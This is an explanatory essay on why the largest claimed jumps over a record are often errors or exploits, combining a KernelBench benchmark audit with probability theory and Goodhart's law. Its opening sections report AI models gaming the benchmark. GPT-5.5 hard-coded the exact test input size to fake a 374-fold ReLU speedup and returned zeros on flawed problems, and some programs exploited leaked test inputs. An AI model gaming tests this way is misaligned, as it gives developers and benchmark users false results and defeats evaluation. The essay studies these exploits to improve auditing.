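# Why the largest claimed jumps over a record are disproportionately errors or exploits

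## What a jump over a record is, and the claim about the largest ones

Many fields keep a record of the best result, such as the fastest program for a task, the highest score on a test for AI models, or the longest throw. A new record usually beats the old one by a little, but occasionally a result appears to beat it by a lot. People who work with data have long distrusted very large improvements because measurement errors produce huge numbers more easily than real advances do. This distrust matters more now that AI models produce thousands of candidate results and automatic tests decide which ones count. Judging how far it is justified requires both probability and evidence.

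### A 374-fold speedup

KernelBench is a set of 250 programming problems for AI models. Each gives the model a short piece of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and asks for a program that does the same computation faster on a graphics chip. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on these problems and then closely examined the programs that passed.

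One of the problems concerns ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone. The test input is a table of 4,096 by 393,216 random numbers, all between 0 and 1, so ReLU doesn't change it. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, wrote a program that returns the input untouched if it has exactly those dimensions and otherwise runs an ordinary, correct ReLU. The output matched PyTorch's, so the program passed the correctness check. Its measured runtime was close to zero, and its recorded speedup over PyTorch was 374 times, the highest in the benchmark.

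Zhang and colleagues caught the trick by multiplying the test numbers by minus one. ReLU should then return zeros, but the program returned the negative numbers. Testing tables of other sizes would not have exposed the trick, because the program computes ReLU properly at every other size.

Simple arithmetic would have made the claimed speedup suspect, even without reading the code. The table holds about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each. A correct ReLU has to read and write all of them, which means moving roughly 12.9 gigabytes. The chip moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a correct program to be 374 times faster than PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take a full second, even though it also does the job in a single pass.

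A *record* is the best score so far on a stated measure; here, PyTorch's running time served as the record. The *claimed gain* is the amount by which a result reportedly beats the record before anyone audits it, here 374-fold. The *evaluator* is whatever turns a candidate into a score. For the ReLU program, it is the random inputs, the comparison with PyTorch and the timer together; in other fields it may be a thermometer, a panel of judges or a clinical trial. A candidate's *true value* is how good it is at what the evaluator ought to measure. KernelBench ought to measure how fast a program computes ReLU, and this program doesn't compute ReLU because it gets every negative number wrong.

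*Search pressure* is how many candidates people or programs try and how strongly they favour the high scorers. Each of the seven models wrote five programs for every problem, about 8,750 in all, and only the fastest passing program for each model and problem counted towards the speedup. The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from its centre, and a heavy tail makes extreme values comparatively common. Under the corrected tests, most of the programs ran somewhat slower than PyTorch, so a 374-fold speedup is very far out in the tail.

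### Five ways to get a gain that isn't there

A *spurious gain* is a claimed gain that mostly vanishes when someone corrects the evaluation, whatever the cause. The causes fall into five kinds:

- Chance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, discuss a web page whose new design seemed to raise conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted) by 337%, on the strength of 12 among 75 visitors against 3 among 82.
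- A bug or a faulty instrument. Three KernelBench problems contained a design mistake that made the right answer zero whatever the input, and GPT-5.5 scored speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times on them by returning zeros.
- An unfair baseline. KernelBench timed PyTorch without a standard hardware acceleration for multiplying matrices, so a program that merely turned the acceleration on could look several times faster.
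- Leakage, meaning that information about the test answers reaches the candidate or its training data. The KernelBench prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so a model can see beforehand that every number will be positive.
- An exploit, such as the ReLU program.

An *error* is a gain that the candidate did nothing to cause, produced by chance, bugs, faulty instruments or unfair baselines. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores well by using a fault in the evaluator instead of doing the task. The word implies no intent. Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU program deliberate because its size check matches the test exactly and is followed by a working ReLU, but the argument about large gains does not depend on whether they are right. Leaked information often makes an exploit possible. Four other exploits had passed the stricter tests, but they did not recur when Zhang and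 colleagues withheld the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write those programs again.

The kinds overlap, as the three problems with a constant answer show. The correct output there is zero for every possible input, so a program that just returns zeros is correct. Zhang and colleagues excluded the problems anyway, because the speedup came from reading the specification, not from skill at writing fast code. On three neighbouring problems, the best programs also used algebraic shortcuts to run more than ten times faster. Zhang and colleagues kept those gains because the answer still depends on the input and the program still computes something. Both decisions seem reasonable, but someone with a different idea of what KernelBench is for could have drawn the line elsewhere, since a gain is spurious only relative to a stated purpose.

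Repeating a measurement guards against chance but very little else. Running the web test again with a few thousand visitors would probably settle whether the new design works, but the ReLU program yields a speedup of about 374 every time it is run.

### Three claims of different strength

The claim that the biggest gains tend to be false can mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

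(a) The shrinkage claim: the largest claimed gains shrink most when someone re-examines them.

(b) The rising-share claim: the share of gains that are spurious goes up with the size of the gain.

(c) The majority claim: most of the largest gains are spurious.

The shrinkage claim can be true even when nobody has made a mistake. Every measurement contains some luck, and the results at the top of a list have usually had more good luck than the rest. A 40% improvement that falls to 25% when carefully rechecked has shrunk a lot, but it may still be the best result anyone has. The claim also needs to be about proportions. If every gain lost a fifth of its size when rechecked, the largest would lose the most percentage points simply because it started out larger.

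Invented numbers show how the other two claims differ. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claimed gains are small and 100 are large, and that 90 of the small ones and 30 of the large ones are spurious. The spurious share is 10% among small gains and 30% among large ones, so the rising-share claim holds. The majority claim fails because 70 of the 100 large gains are real, and a laboratory that threw out every large result would lose those 70 along with the 30 spurious ones. If instead 60% of gains were spurious at every size, the majority claim would hold and the rising-share claim would fail, and the size of a gain would not help predict whether it was real. People often complain that large gains are "disproportionately" spurious, which commits them only to the rising-share claim.

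The rising-share claim and the majority claim are both about the fraction of gains of a given size that are errors or exploits. Estimating that fraction requires counting all gains of that size, including those nobody had reason to question, so a collection of notorious failures is not enough. KernelBench-Verified singles out seven problems with gains above tenfold, of which four were spurious (ReLU and the three problems with a constant answer) and three were genuine. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases because each was instructive, so four in seven is not an estimate of the overall rate and cannot support the majority claim. They also had two AI models read the code of 453 programs that still beat PyTorch after the corrections. Both models flagged six, and a manual review confirmed four as exploits, or 0.9% of the programs. This rate is unsuitable for judging the original claims because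 the stricter tests had already removed the ReLU program and others like it.

Among the surviving programs, the size of the speedup alone did not separate the correct from the faulty. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, that ran 8.5 times faster than PyTorch by doing in one pass what PyTorch did in seven steps. It was correct on every test. Kimi K2.6 wrote a program for a different problem that ran 8.3 times faster but multiplied by the wrong entries of a list. It also passed, because the answer was an average over about a billion random numbers and the wrong entries barely changed it.

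The web test also shows the need for a denominator, this time in judging whether a result is due to chance. The site that published it reported a p-value of 0.009, meaning that if the new design made no difference, a gap at least this wide would turn up in about one test in a hundred. The probability that the result is real also depends on how many ideas of this kind work and how often a test this small would detect one that does, so it is not the 99% that many readers infer. Kohavi and colleagues put the detection rate at about 3% and assumed that a third of ideas work, the highest success rate in their collection. Out of 1,000 such tests, about 330 would involve a design that works, and about 10 of those would show a significant improvement. The other 670 would produce about 17 significant improvements by luck, at the usual threshold. So 17 of the 27 apparent successes, or 63%, would be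 false.

### Twyman's law

The folk form of the claim is Twyman's law, which Kohavi and colleagues give as "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". The word "usually" makes this a version of the majority claim, and a broad one, because it covers figures that are merely interesting. In another version, errors become more likely as the data become more unusual, which is the rising-share claim. Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu report in their chapter *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020) that Twyman apparently never put the law in writing and that several variants exist, so nobody can settle which one he meant.

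William Anthony (Tony) Twyman measured audiences for British radio and television for more than fifty years. According to Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014), he studied mathematics at Cambridge, later studied and taught experimental psychology at Birkbeck College in London, and became a director of Attwood Statistics, the firm that set up the first audience measurement service for commercial television. He was technical adviser to BARB, which oversees British television ratings, from 1982 until he retired in 2010. He died in 2014, aged 82. The obituary does not mention the law.

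The law would come naturally to people in that line of work, because an established programme's audience seldom doubles in a week and a measuring system can go wrong at any time. People who run experiments on websites now use it too. Kohavi (2023), in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, cites it when advising readers to be sceptical of surprising published results in which a small change to a page appears to have a big effect. He admits that his own book and online class both open with such examples.

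### What each kind of evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on the three claims, and they have different weaknesses. Probability theory can show under which assumptions a very large gain points to an error, but not which assumptions hold in a given field. The most important assumption is how heavy the tails are. The main difficulty is that true value is normally hidden. Controlled experiments avoid this by creating a setting in which the experimenter knows both the score and the true value, and can observe them diverge as the search goes on. These settings are artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real benchmark or laboratory.

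Audits check every result in a set, so they provide the denominator for an error rate, but they find only the faults that the auditors thought to test for. Kimi's program with the wrong entries, for example, passed four separate input tests. Surveys compare many first reports with later, larger studies of the same thing, so they are well suited to testing the shrinkage claim, but they seldom reveal why a particular gain shrank. Case reports can trace a false result to a loose cable or a line of code, but they don't show how common such results are, because people write up the spectacular ones. The history of technology can establish how often *genuine discontinuities* occur, meaning real advances that far exceed what the earlier trend predicted. It is a poor guide to how many false claims accompanied them, because a withdrawn record usually drops out of the data.

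## Probability theory: when a very large gain points to an error

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all actually worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. At least one estimate will usually be positive by luck, and the analyst will pick the option with the highest. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the analyst will overestimate the value of the chosen option by an average of 0.85.

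Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises whenever people rank options by imperfect estimates and take the top estimate at face value. The effect grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless options, the average disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the errors, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ more, because luck then changes the ranking less often. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the disappointment for three options at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because a simulation error understated the effect.

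Picking the top option may still be the right decision, but Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the forecast is too optimistic because it uses the same estimates that decided the choice.

Estimates are unbiased if, for a fixed true value, many of them would average out to the truth. Someone looking at a ranking knows the estimate but not the true value, so unbiased estimates can still mislead them. *The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction to the subject by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, illustrates this with a model in which charities save varying numbers of lives per million dollars, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50. A charity with an estimate of 250 might save 200 lives and have been overestimated by 50, or save 300 and have been underestimated by 50. The two errors are equally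 likely, but charities that save 200 are about twelve times as common as charities that save 300, so an overestimate is far more probable.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a *prior*, meaning what one would have guessed before seeing the estimate:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's model the ratio of the spreads is 0.5, so α is 0.8. With a prior guess of zero, the estimate of 250 becomes 200. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Across ten thousand simulated rankings of 30 charities, the unadjusted estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high. After the adjustment, it was as likely to be too low as too high.

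This supports the shrinkage claim, but it doesn't quite show the stricter claim that the largest gains lose the greatest *proportion* of their size. With a prior guess of zero and equally noisy estimates, every estimate loses the same fifth. The stricter claim holds if the average true gain is above zero. For example, with an average of 5% and the same α of 0.8, a claimed gain of 10% shrinks to 9%, losing a tenth, while a claimed gain of 50% shrinks to 41%, losing nearly a fifth.

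The strict form can also hold when some estimates are noisier than others, which is probably the more important case in practice. titotal mixed 15 charities of the original kind with 15 speculative ones, which were no better on average but had errors four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. For the speculative charities α is 0.2, so their estimates should shrink by four fifths.

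The formula is hard to apply outside a simulation because it requires the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, and nobody observes either directly. Some evaluators use a rougher discount. According to titotal, GiveWell, which ranks charities, multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence for an effect on income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, and some critics find the effect implausibly large.

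The model implies neither the rising-share claim nor the majority claim, because every estimate in it contains the same kind of error, so there is no separate class of spurious gains to count. The formula would also turn an estimate of 25,000 lives into 20,000, which is 200 standard deviations above the average charity. Anyone who saw the original estimate would suspect a misplaced decimal point. The formula does not allow for such a mistake, because it assumes that all errors come from one bell curve with a spread of 50.

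### The odds that a gain of a given size is spurious

Suppose every claimed gain is either genuine, meaning it is as large as it appears, or spurious, meaning there was no real improvement. Let *b* be the share of claimed gains that are spurious. Each group has its own *density* at a size *x*, which is the fraction of that group's gains that fall in a band one percentage point wide around *x*.

Out of N claimed gains, bN are spurious and (1 − b)N are genuine. Multiplying each number by the group's density at *x* gives the number of spurious and genuine gains in the band, and dividing one by the other gives the odds:

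odds(spurious given x) = [b / (1 − b)] × [density of spurious gains at x / density of genuine gains at x]

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies two factors. The first is the odds before anyone looks at the size of the gain. The second is how much the size should change those odds.

Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that 1% of claimed gains are spurious. Let genuine gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%, so that each further 5 percentage points makes a gain about 2.7 times rarer. The density is (1/5)e^(−x/5), with *x* in percent. Let spurious gains be log-uniform between 1% and 10,000%, so that a fault is as likely to produce a gain between 1% and 10% as one between 1,000% and 10,000%. The density is 1/(9.21x), where 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. This distribution assumes that bugs have no natural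 scale, because a wrong unit or a stopped clock can produce a number of almost any size.

Of a million claimed gains, 10,000 are then spurious and 990,000 are genuine. About 22 of the spurious gains lie within half a percentage point of 50%, but only about 9 of the genuine ones do. So a claimed gain of 50% has a 71% chance of being spurious, even though 99% of all claimed gains are genuine.

The result changes if genuine gains instead follow a Lomax distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 2.5%, and the other inputs stay the same. The mean is still 5%, but the density is 0.6(1 + x/2.5)^(−2.5), which falls far more slowly at large sizes. About 294 genuine gains now lie within half a point of 50%, against the same 22 spurious ones, so the chance that a gain of this size is spurious drops to 7%.

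| Claimed gain | Chance it is spurious if genuine gains are exponential | Chance it is spurious if genuine gains are Lomax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 71% | 6.9% |
| 100% | over 99.9% | 16% |
| 1,000% | over 99.9% | 85% |

The chance of a fault rises with the size of the gain in both columns, apart from a small dip between 1% and 5% in the exponential column, so the rising-share claim holds either way. However, going from a 50% gain to a 100% gain multiplies the odds of a fault by about 11,000 in the exponential case and by less than 3 in the Lomax case. A spurious gain becomes more likely than a genuine one at about 45% if genuine gains are exponential, and at about 300% if they are Lomax.

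The break-even point also depends less on *b*, the overall fault rate, when genuine gains are exponential than when they are Lomax. With exponential gains, raising *b* from 0.1% to 10% lowers the break-even point only from 58% to 31%, so an auditor could be wrong about *b* by a factor of a hundred and still be right to disbelieve a doubling. With Lomax gains, the same change lowers the break-even point from about 1,430% to 58%, so the auditor would need a good estimate of *b* before saying anything useful about a doubling.

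An error rate for "gains of 100%" can mean the rate among gains of about 100% or among gains of 100% or more, and the two can differ greatly. In the Lomax case, a gain of exactly 100% has a 16% probability of being spurious, but 57% of all gains of 100% or more are spurious, because that group includes the enormous gains that almost always come from faults. The claim that most such gains are spurious is therefore true of the group as a whole, but not of gains at or just above 100%.

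The formula also gives the expected true gain for any claimed gain, if a spurious gain counts as zero. In the exponential case, the expected true gain is 19.7% for a claim of 20%, but only 14.6% for a claim of 50% and almost nothing for a claim of 100%. It peaks at about 30%, for claims of around 35%. Someone choosing between two unaudited results should therefore prefer a claimed gain of 20% to one of 50%. In the Lomax case, the expected true gain is still 84% for a claim of 100%. It peaks at about 162%, for claims of around 500%, and falls to 145% for a claim of 1,000%.

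Research on success in organisations has found something similar. *A normative theory of luck* compares several models of how performance relates to merit. In some of them, expected merit levels off above a certain level of performance. In a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu, it can fall, because the most extreme successes tend to occur where early luck compounds and outweighs merit.

The numbers in the table shouldn't be taken too seriously. The ReLU program's 374-fold speedup is a gain of 37,300%, above the 10,000% limit, so under the current formula it would be certainly genuine. Raising the limit to 100,000% fixes that and lowers the odds everywhere else by a fifth. The true distributions of spurious and genuine gains in any field have to be measured.

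### A rare fault can outweigh strong evidence

The same arithmetic applies when the evidence is many repeated results instead of one large one. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory can test for a trace element found in British clay, but each test is wrong 30% of the time. The makers of 1% of pots added the element themselves, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

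The first few positive results raise the probability of a British origin, which peaks at about 95% after five in a row. An ordinary British pot tests positive 70% of the time, and a treated pot 90%. Each positive therefore multiplies the odds that the pot was treated, rather than ordinary and British, by 9/7, and twenty in a row multiply them by about 150. After twenty, the probability of a British origin has fallen to 62%, and it keeps falling towards 50% with more positives. A mixture of positives and negatives would have been more convincing, because that is what repeated tests of an ordinary British pot should produce.

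Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. If the odds of guilt start out even and 1% of line-ups are biased so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, the probability of guilt cannot reach 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect.

In both examples the probability returns to its starting value. Learning that a pot was probably treated is no evidence that it came from Italy. Likewise, a fault in the evaluator makes a score uninformative, but it doesn't show that the candidate is bad. A program timed with a broken clock, for example, may still be fast.

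*Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies related reasoning to very small probabilities. If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe in that case. If each of those chances is one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

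The tiny p-values that scientists often report with a record also don't account for faulty measurements. If luck would produce a laboratory's result once in a billion attempts, but one in a hundred of its measurements is faulty, more data would reduce the probability of a lucky result but not the probability of a fault.

### Which tail is heavier

The table reflects a more general result about measurements that conflict sharply with expectations. A claimed gain is the sum of a true value and an error. When the sum is far larger than usual, at least one of the two must be unusual, and which one is more likely to be depends on the shapes of the tails of their probability distributions.

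Suppose the true value and the error both follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and they add up to a measurement of 10. The logarithm of a bell curve's density falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the centre. If one part accounts for the whole 10, the fall is proportional to 10² = 100. If each contributes 5, it is proportional to 5² + 5² = 50. An even split is therefore far more probable, so the best estimate of the true value is 5, and it stays at half the measurement however extreme the measurement becomes. This is why the shrinkage formula reduced 25,000 lives to 20,000.

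With a heavy tail, a very large gain is more likely to come from one enormous value than from two moderately large ones, so the heavy-tailed part accounts for almost all of it. The estimate therefore moves back towards the prior if the error has the heavier tail, and stays close to the observation if the true values do.

Philip Dawid, in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan, in 1979, were among the first to work out the conditions for this. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews the literature that followed. It reports proofs that, as the conflict between two sources of information grows more extreme, heavy-tailed models typically favour one source and wholly or partly reject the other. O'Hagan and Pericchi consider this more reasonable than the compromise between bell curves, which can be a value that neither source supports. They caution that the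 proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine practical use.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version that applies directly to record-hunting. They add a true value V to an independent error X and ask for the average V among candidates with a total above a threshold *t*, as *t* grows without limit. There are two theorems:

- If X is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V among the selected candidates approaches the average V of all candidates. Choosing the very highest scorers is then no better than choosing at random.
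- If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, as a bell curve does, and V has no upper limit, the average V among the selected candidates grows without limit. The top scorers are really better, even though their scores overstate how much.

Neither theorem covers an exponential error, or cases in which both tails are heavy to about the same degree. Both theorems also require the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. The ReLU program shows how independence can fail, since it got its score by leaving out the work.

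The share of claimed gains that are spurious can even fall as the gains get larger. If genuine gains still follow the Lomax distribution and the fault rate is still 1%, but spurious gains are now exponential with a mean of 5%, then a claimed gain of 5% has a 1.9% chance of being spurious and a claimed gain of 50% has only a 0.03% chance. Something like this could happen in a field where the only fault is a slightly jittery timer and real breakthroughs occur now and then.

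### One big jump

Claimed gains often have more than two ingredients. A faster program may combine several changes to the code with some luck in the timing and perhaps a bug. For heavy-tailed ingredients, probability theorists have a rule known as the principle of a single big jump. In the form that Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, give for independent quantities Y₁ to Yₙ from the same distribution, it reads:

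P(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > y) ~ P(max(Y₁, …, Yₙ) > y)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *y* grows, so a very large total almost always contains one term that exceeds the threshold by itself. The rule holds for subexponential distributions. Foss and colleagues note that these include all the heavy-tailed distributions common in applications.

The difference is large for the two distributions in the table. Two independent contributions, each with a mean of 5%, can total more than 100%. One of them exceeds 100% alone in about 10% of those cases if the contributions are exponential, and in 94% if they are Lomax.

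If gains are heavy-tailed, an auditor who sees a huge one should look for a single cause and be suspicious of the explanation that a dozen unrelated small improvements all went unusually well at once. Whether that cause is more likely to be a discovery or a defect depends on which produces jumps of that size more often.

Gains that compound from many small improvements are an important exception. Speedups multiply, so ten changes that each make a program 20% faster together make it 6.2 times as fast. When many independent factors multiply, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Genuine gains may therefore be heavy-tailed in fields where improvements compound, even though each step is modest. In that case, the developers should be able to show what each step contributed.

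### What decides the answer

Whether a very large gain points to an error thus depends on the three quantities in the odds formula: the overall share of spurious gains, the density of genuine gains at that size, and the density of spurious gains at that size. Searching through many candidates can change all three.

The distribution of spurious gains depends heavily on the evaluator. A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that makes the timer record almost no time can show a gain of thousands of percent. On an exam marked out of 100 with a record of 90, no fault can produce a gain of more than 10 points. False gains on the exam will therefore be similar in size to real ones, so size does little to distinguish them.

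The tail of the genuine gains is harder to estimate. Researchers have estimated it for medical trials and online experiments, where they have thousands of results, but most fields have far fewer. In the Lomax case, only about one genuine gain in 260 reaches 100%. A list of 100 carefully verified past gains would contain none that large about two times in three, and anyone using it to judge a claimed doubling would then have to extrapolate.

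## Goodhart theory: how a longer search finds the evaluator's faults

The odds formula takes claimed gains as given. But a search keeps the high scorers among many candidates, and this selection can itself break the link between score and true value. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in British monetary policy, writing in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in the later wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

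### Four ways for a score to fail

The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional. This is the optimizer's curse: the top scorers have usually had lucky noise.
- Extremal. Selection reaches candidates so unlike the familiar ones that the old relation between score and true value no longer holds.
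- Causal. Someone raises the score by a route that doesn't pass through true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic judge may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial. Another party with its own aims manipulates the score. In the traditional story, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

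Several of these failures can happen at once. The ReLU program is an extremal failure, because nobody had checked the KernelBench test against programs written around its exact input size. If Zhang and colleagues are right that the model wrote the program this way deliberately, it is also an adversarial failure.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that the four types of Goodhart failure tend to appear in a rough order as a search gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, we can infer little about what a longer search will find from a short one whose result was only slightly worse than its score suggested.

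### Why the extremal kind gives so little warning

Ordinary data are enough to predict the regressional loss. Timing the same hundred programs twice shows how much the timer's readings vary, and the shrinkage formula uses that variation to calculate how much to lower the winner's score. This correction still works at the top of the ranking because the timing noise is the same there as in the rest of the ranking.

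Nobody yet has the data that would reveal an extremal failure. People trust a score because someone compared it with true value on the candidates available at the time. A record-breaking candidate scores higher than all of those, so trusting its score means extrapolating, and a larger gain means extrapolating further.

A basketball coach who compared players between 1.80 and 2.10 metres tall, for example, would probably find that the taller ones did better. The coach couldn't tell from these players that someone much taller might have trouble walking. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

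Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to such a failure, one of which is a model that is too simple. In an invented example, true value equals the score minus a hundredth of its square. For scores up to 5, the two differ by at most 0.25, which a little noise would hide. True value peaks at 25 when the score is 50, then falls to zero at a score of 100 and −200 at a score of 200. The relation is the same throughout, but the early data covered too narrow a range of scores to show the decline.

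The other route is a change of regime, where the relation between the measurement and the true value differs beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate on ordinary days but read too low in a storm, when the wind exceeds its design limit. Checking it more carefully on ordinary days would not reveal the fault.

In principle, a prior that allowed for such breaks would deal with them, as it does with regressional error. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can rely on this, because the search selects candidates that look good under that prior, and the prior would have to account in advance for the problems in those candidates.

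An unfamiliar candidate may still be excellent. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, made a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of human play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The rules of Go determine the winner however strange the moves are, so this evaluator, unlike most, was as reliable for unfamiliar moves as for familiar ones.

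### What more search does

In the exponential case from the previous section, 1% of candidates carry a fault. Suppose a search tries N independent candidates and reports the highest scorer. The chance that at least one candidate carries a fault is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Candidates tried | At least one carries a fault | Expected best genuine gain | Winner is a fault | Expected true gain of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
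| 10 | 10% | 15% | 7% | 14% |
| 40 | 33% | 21% | 24% | 16% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 48% | 14% |
| 500 | 99% | 34% | 95% | 1.6% |

The largest genuine gain rises by only about 11.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in search, while the largest gain from a fault grows much faster. Among 500 candidates there are about five faults, and the largest typically shows a gain of about 3,000%.

The last column, which counts a fault as a true gain of zero, peaks at around 40 candidates and then falls. Beyond that point, someone who reports the top scorer without auditing it does worse by searching longer. The best genuine candidate among 500 still has a true gain of 34% on average, but a fault nearly always scores higher.

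With Lomax gains, the heavy-tailed alternative, the winner's expected true gain doesn't fall in this range. It rises from less than 29% with 10 candidates to about 160% with 500, even though a fault still wins about 86% of searches through 500 candidates. Rare, enormous successes account for much of that average. So whether more search helps or hurts an unaudited searcher again depends on how heavy the tail of the genuine gains is.

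One proposed remedy is the *quantilizer*, described by Demski and Garrabrant. It picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted set of candidates instead of taking the best one. If the average error over the whole set is *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c/f*, since at worst all the error is in the top fraction. In the example above, *c* is about 11 percentage points. Picking from the top half therefore limits the expected overestimate to 22 points. Picking from the top 1% allows 1,086 points, and the actual figure is very close to that because nearly all the error is at the top. A useful guarantee therefore requires giving up most of the gain from searching, which record-hunters are usually unwilling to do.

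### Staying close to the starting point

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the search near candidates that people already understand. Developers do this when they train language models on human feedback. A second model, trained on people's judgements, scores the answers, and training shifts the language model's behaviour, or *policy*, towards higher scores. Training also penalises the policy for drifting far from where it began.

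The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as P puts more weight on things that were rare under Q.

The theorems of Kwa and colleagues in the previous section were about candidates above a threshold, but their main result is about this penalty. If the score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target, however high, and any limit on drift, however small, some policy reaches the target without exceeding the limit.

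Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting policy scores above 10,000 once in 100 million answers. A new policy that does so once in a thousand, and is otherwise the same, raises the average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. Now suppose the starting policy also scores above a million once in a trillion answers. Raising that rate to once in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but with a divergence of about 0.00015. Still higher scores can produce the same gain with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

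If each extra point instead makes a score 2.7 times rarer, as in an exponential tail, the same manoeuvre requires a divergence of about 10, however far into the tail it reaches. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any light tail, a small divergence can raise the average score only slightly.

If true value is light-tailed and only the error makes the score heavy-tailed, true value stays near its starting level while the score grows without limit, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This result holds even if error and true value are not independent, but the average score under the starting policy must be finite, and in the version for language models the score must depend only on the finished text. If instead error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

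Such a policy would be hard to spot, because it behaves normally at least 999 times in a thousand. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and Kwa and colleagues point out that training may well find a different high-scoring one. They also note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophe.

### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions, but it is hard to replace with a milder one. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is unbiased at every level of true value and never heavy-tailed. True value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the mean have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others are measured perfectly. A candidate can then score above 5 either by having a true value above 5 or by having a mediocre true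 value and a large error, and the second is roughly 20,000 times as common. However high the threshold goes, the average true value of the candidates above it stays less than one standard deviation above the mean.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separated a weak form of the law, in which pushing the score further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the tail of the error decides between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and defined four outcomes as the threshold on the score rises:

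- No Goodhart: score and true value stay correlated among the selected candidates, and average true value heads for its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but average true value still heads for its maximum.
- Weak: average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: average true value sinks to its minimum.

They worked out two cases. In the first, true value and error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Above a high threshold *m*, average true value is approximately

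m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.25 and the two are independent, the fraction is 0.8, the same as α in the charity example. If better candidates tend to have larger errors, with a covariance of 0.25, the fraction falls to 0.71. A covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1. The outcome is benign in all three cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume here that true value varies more than the error does. Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so higher scores go with worse candidates even though both tails are light.

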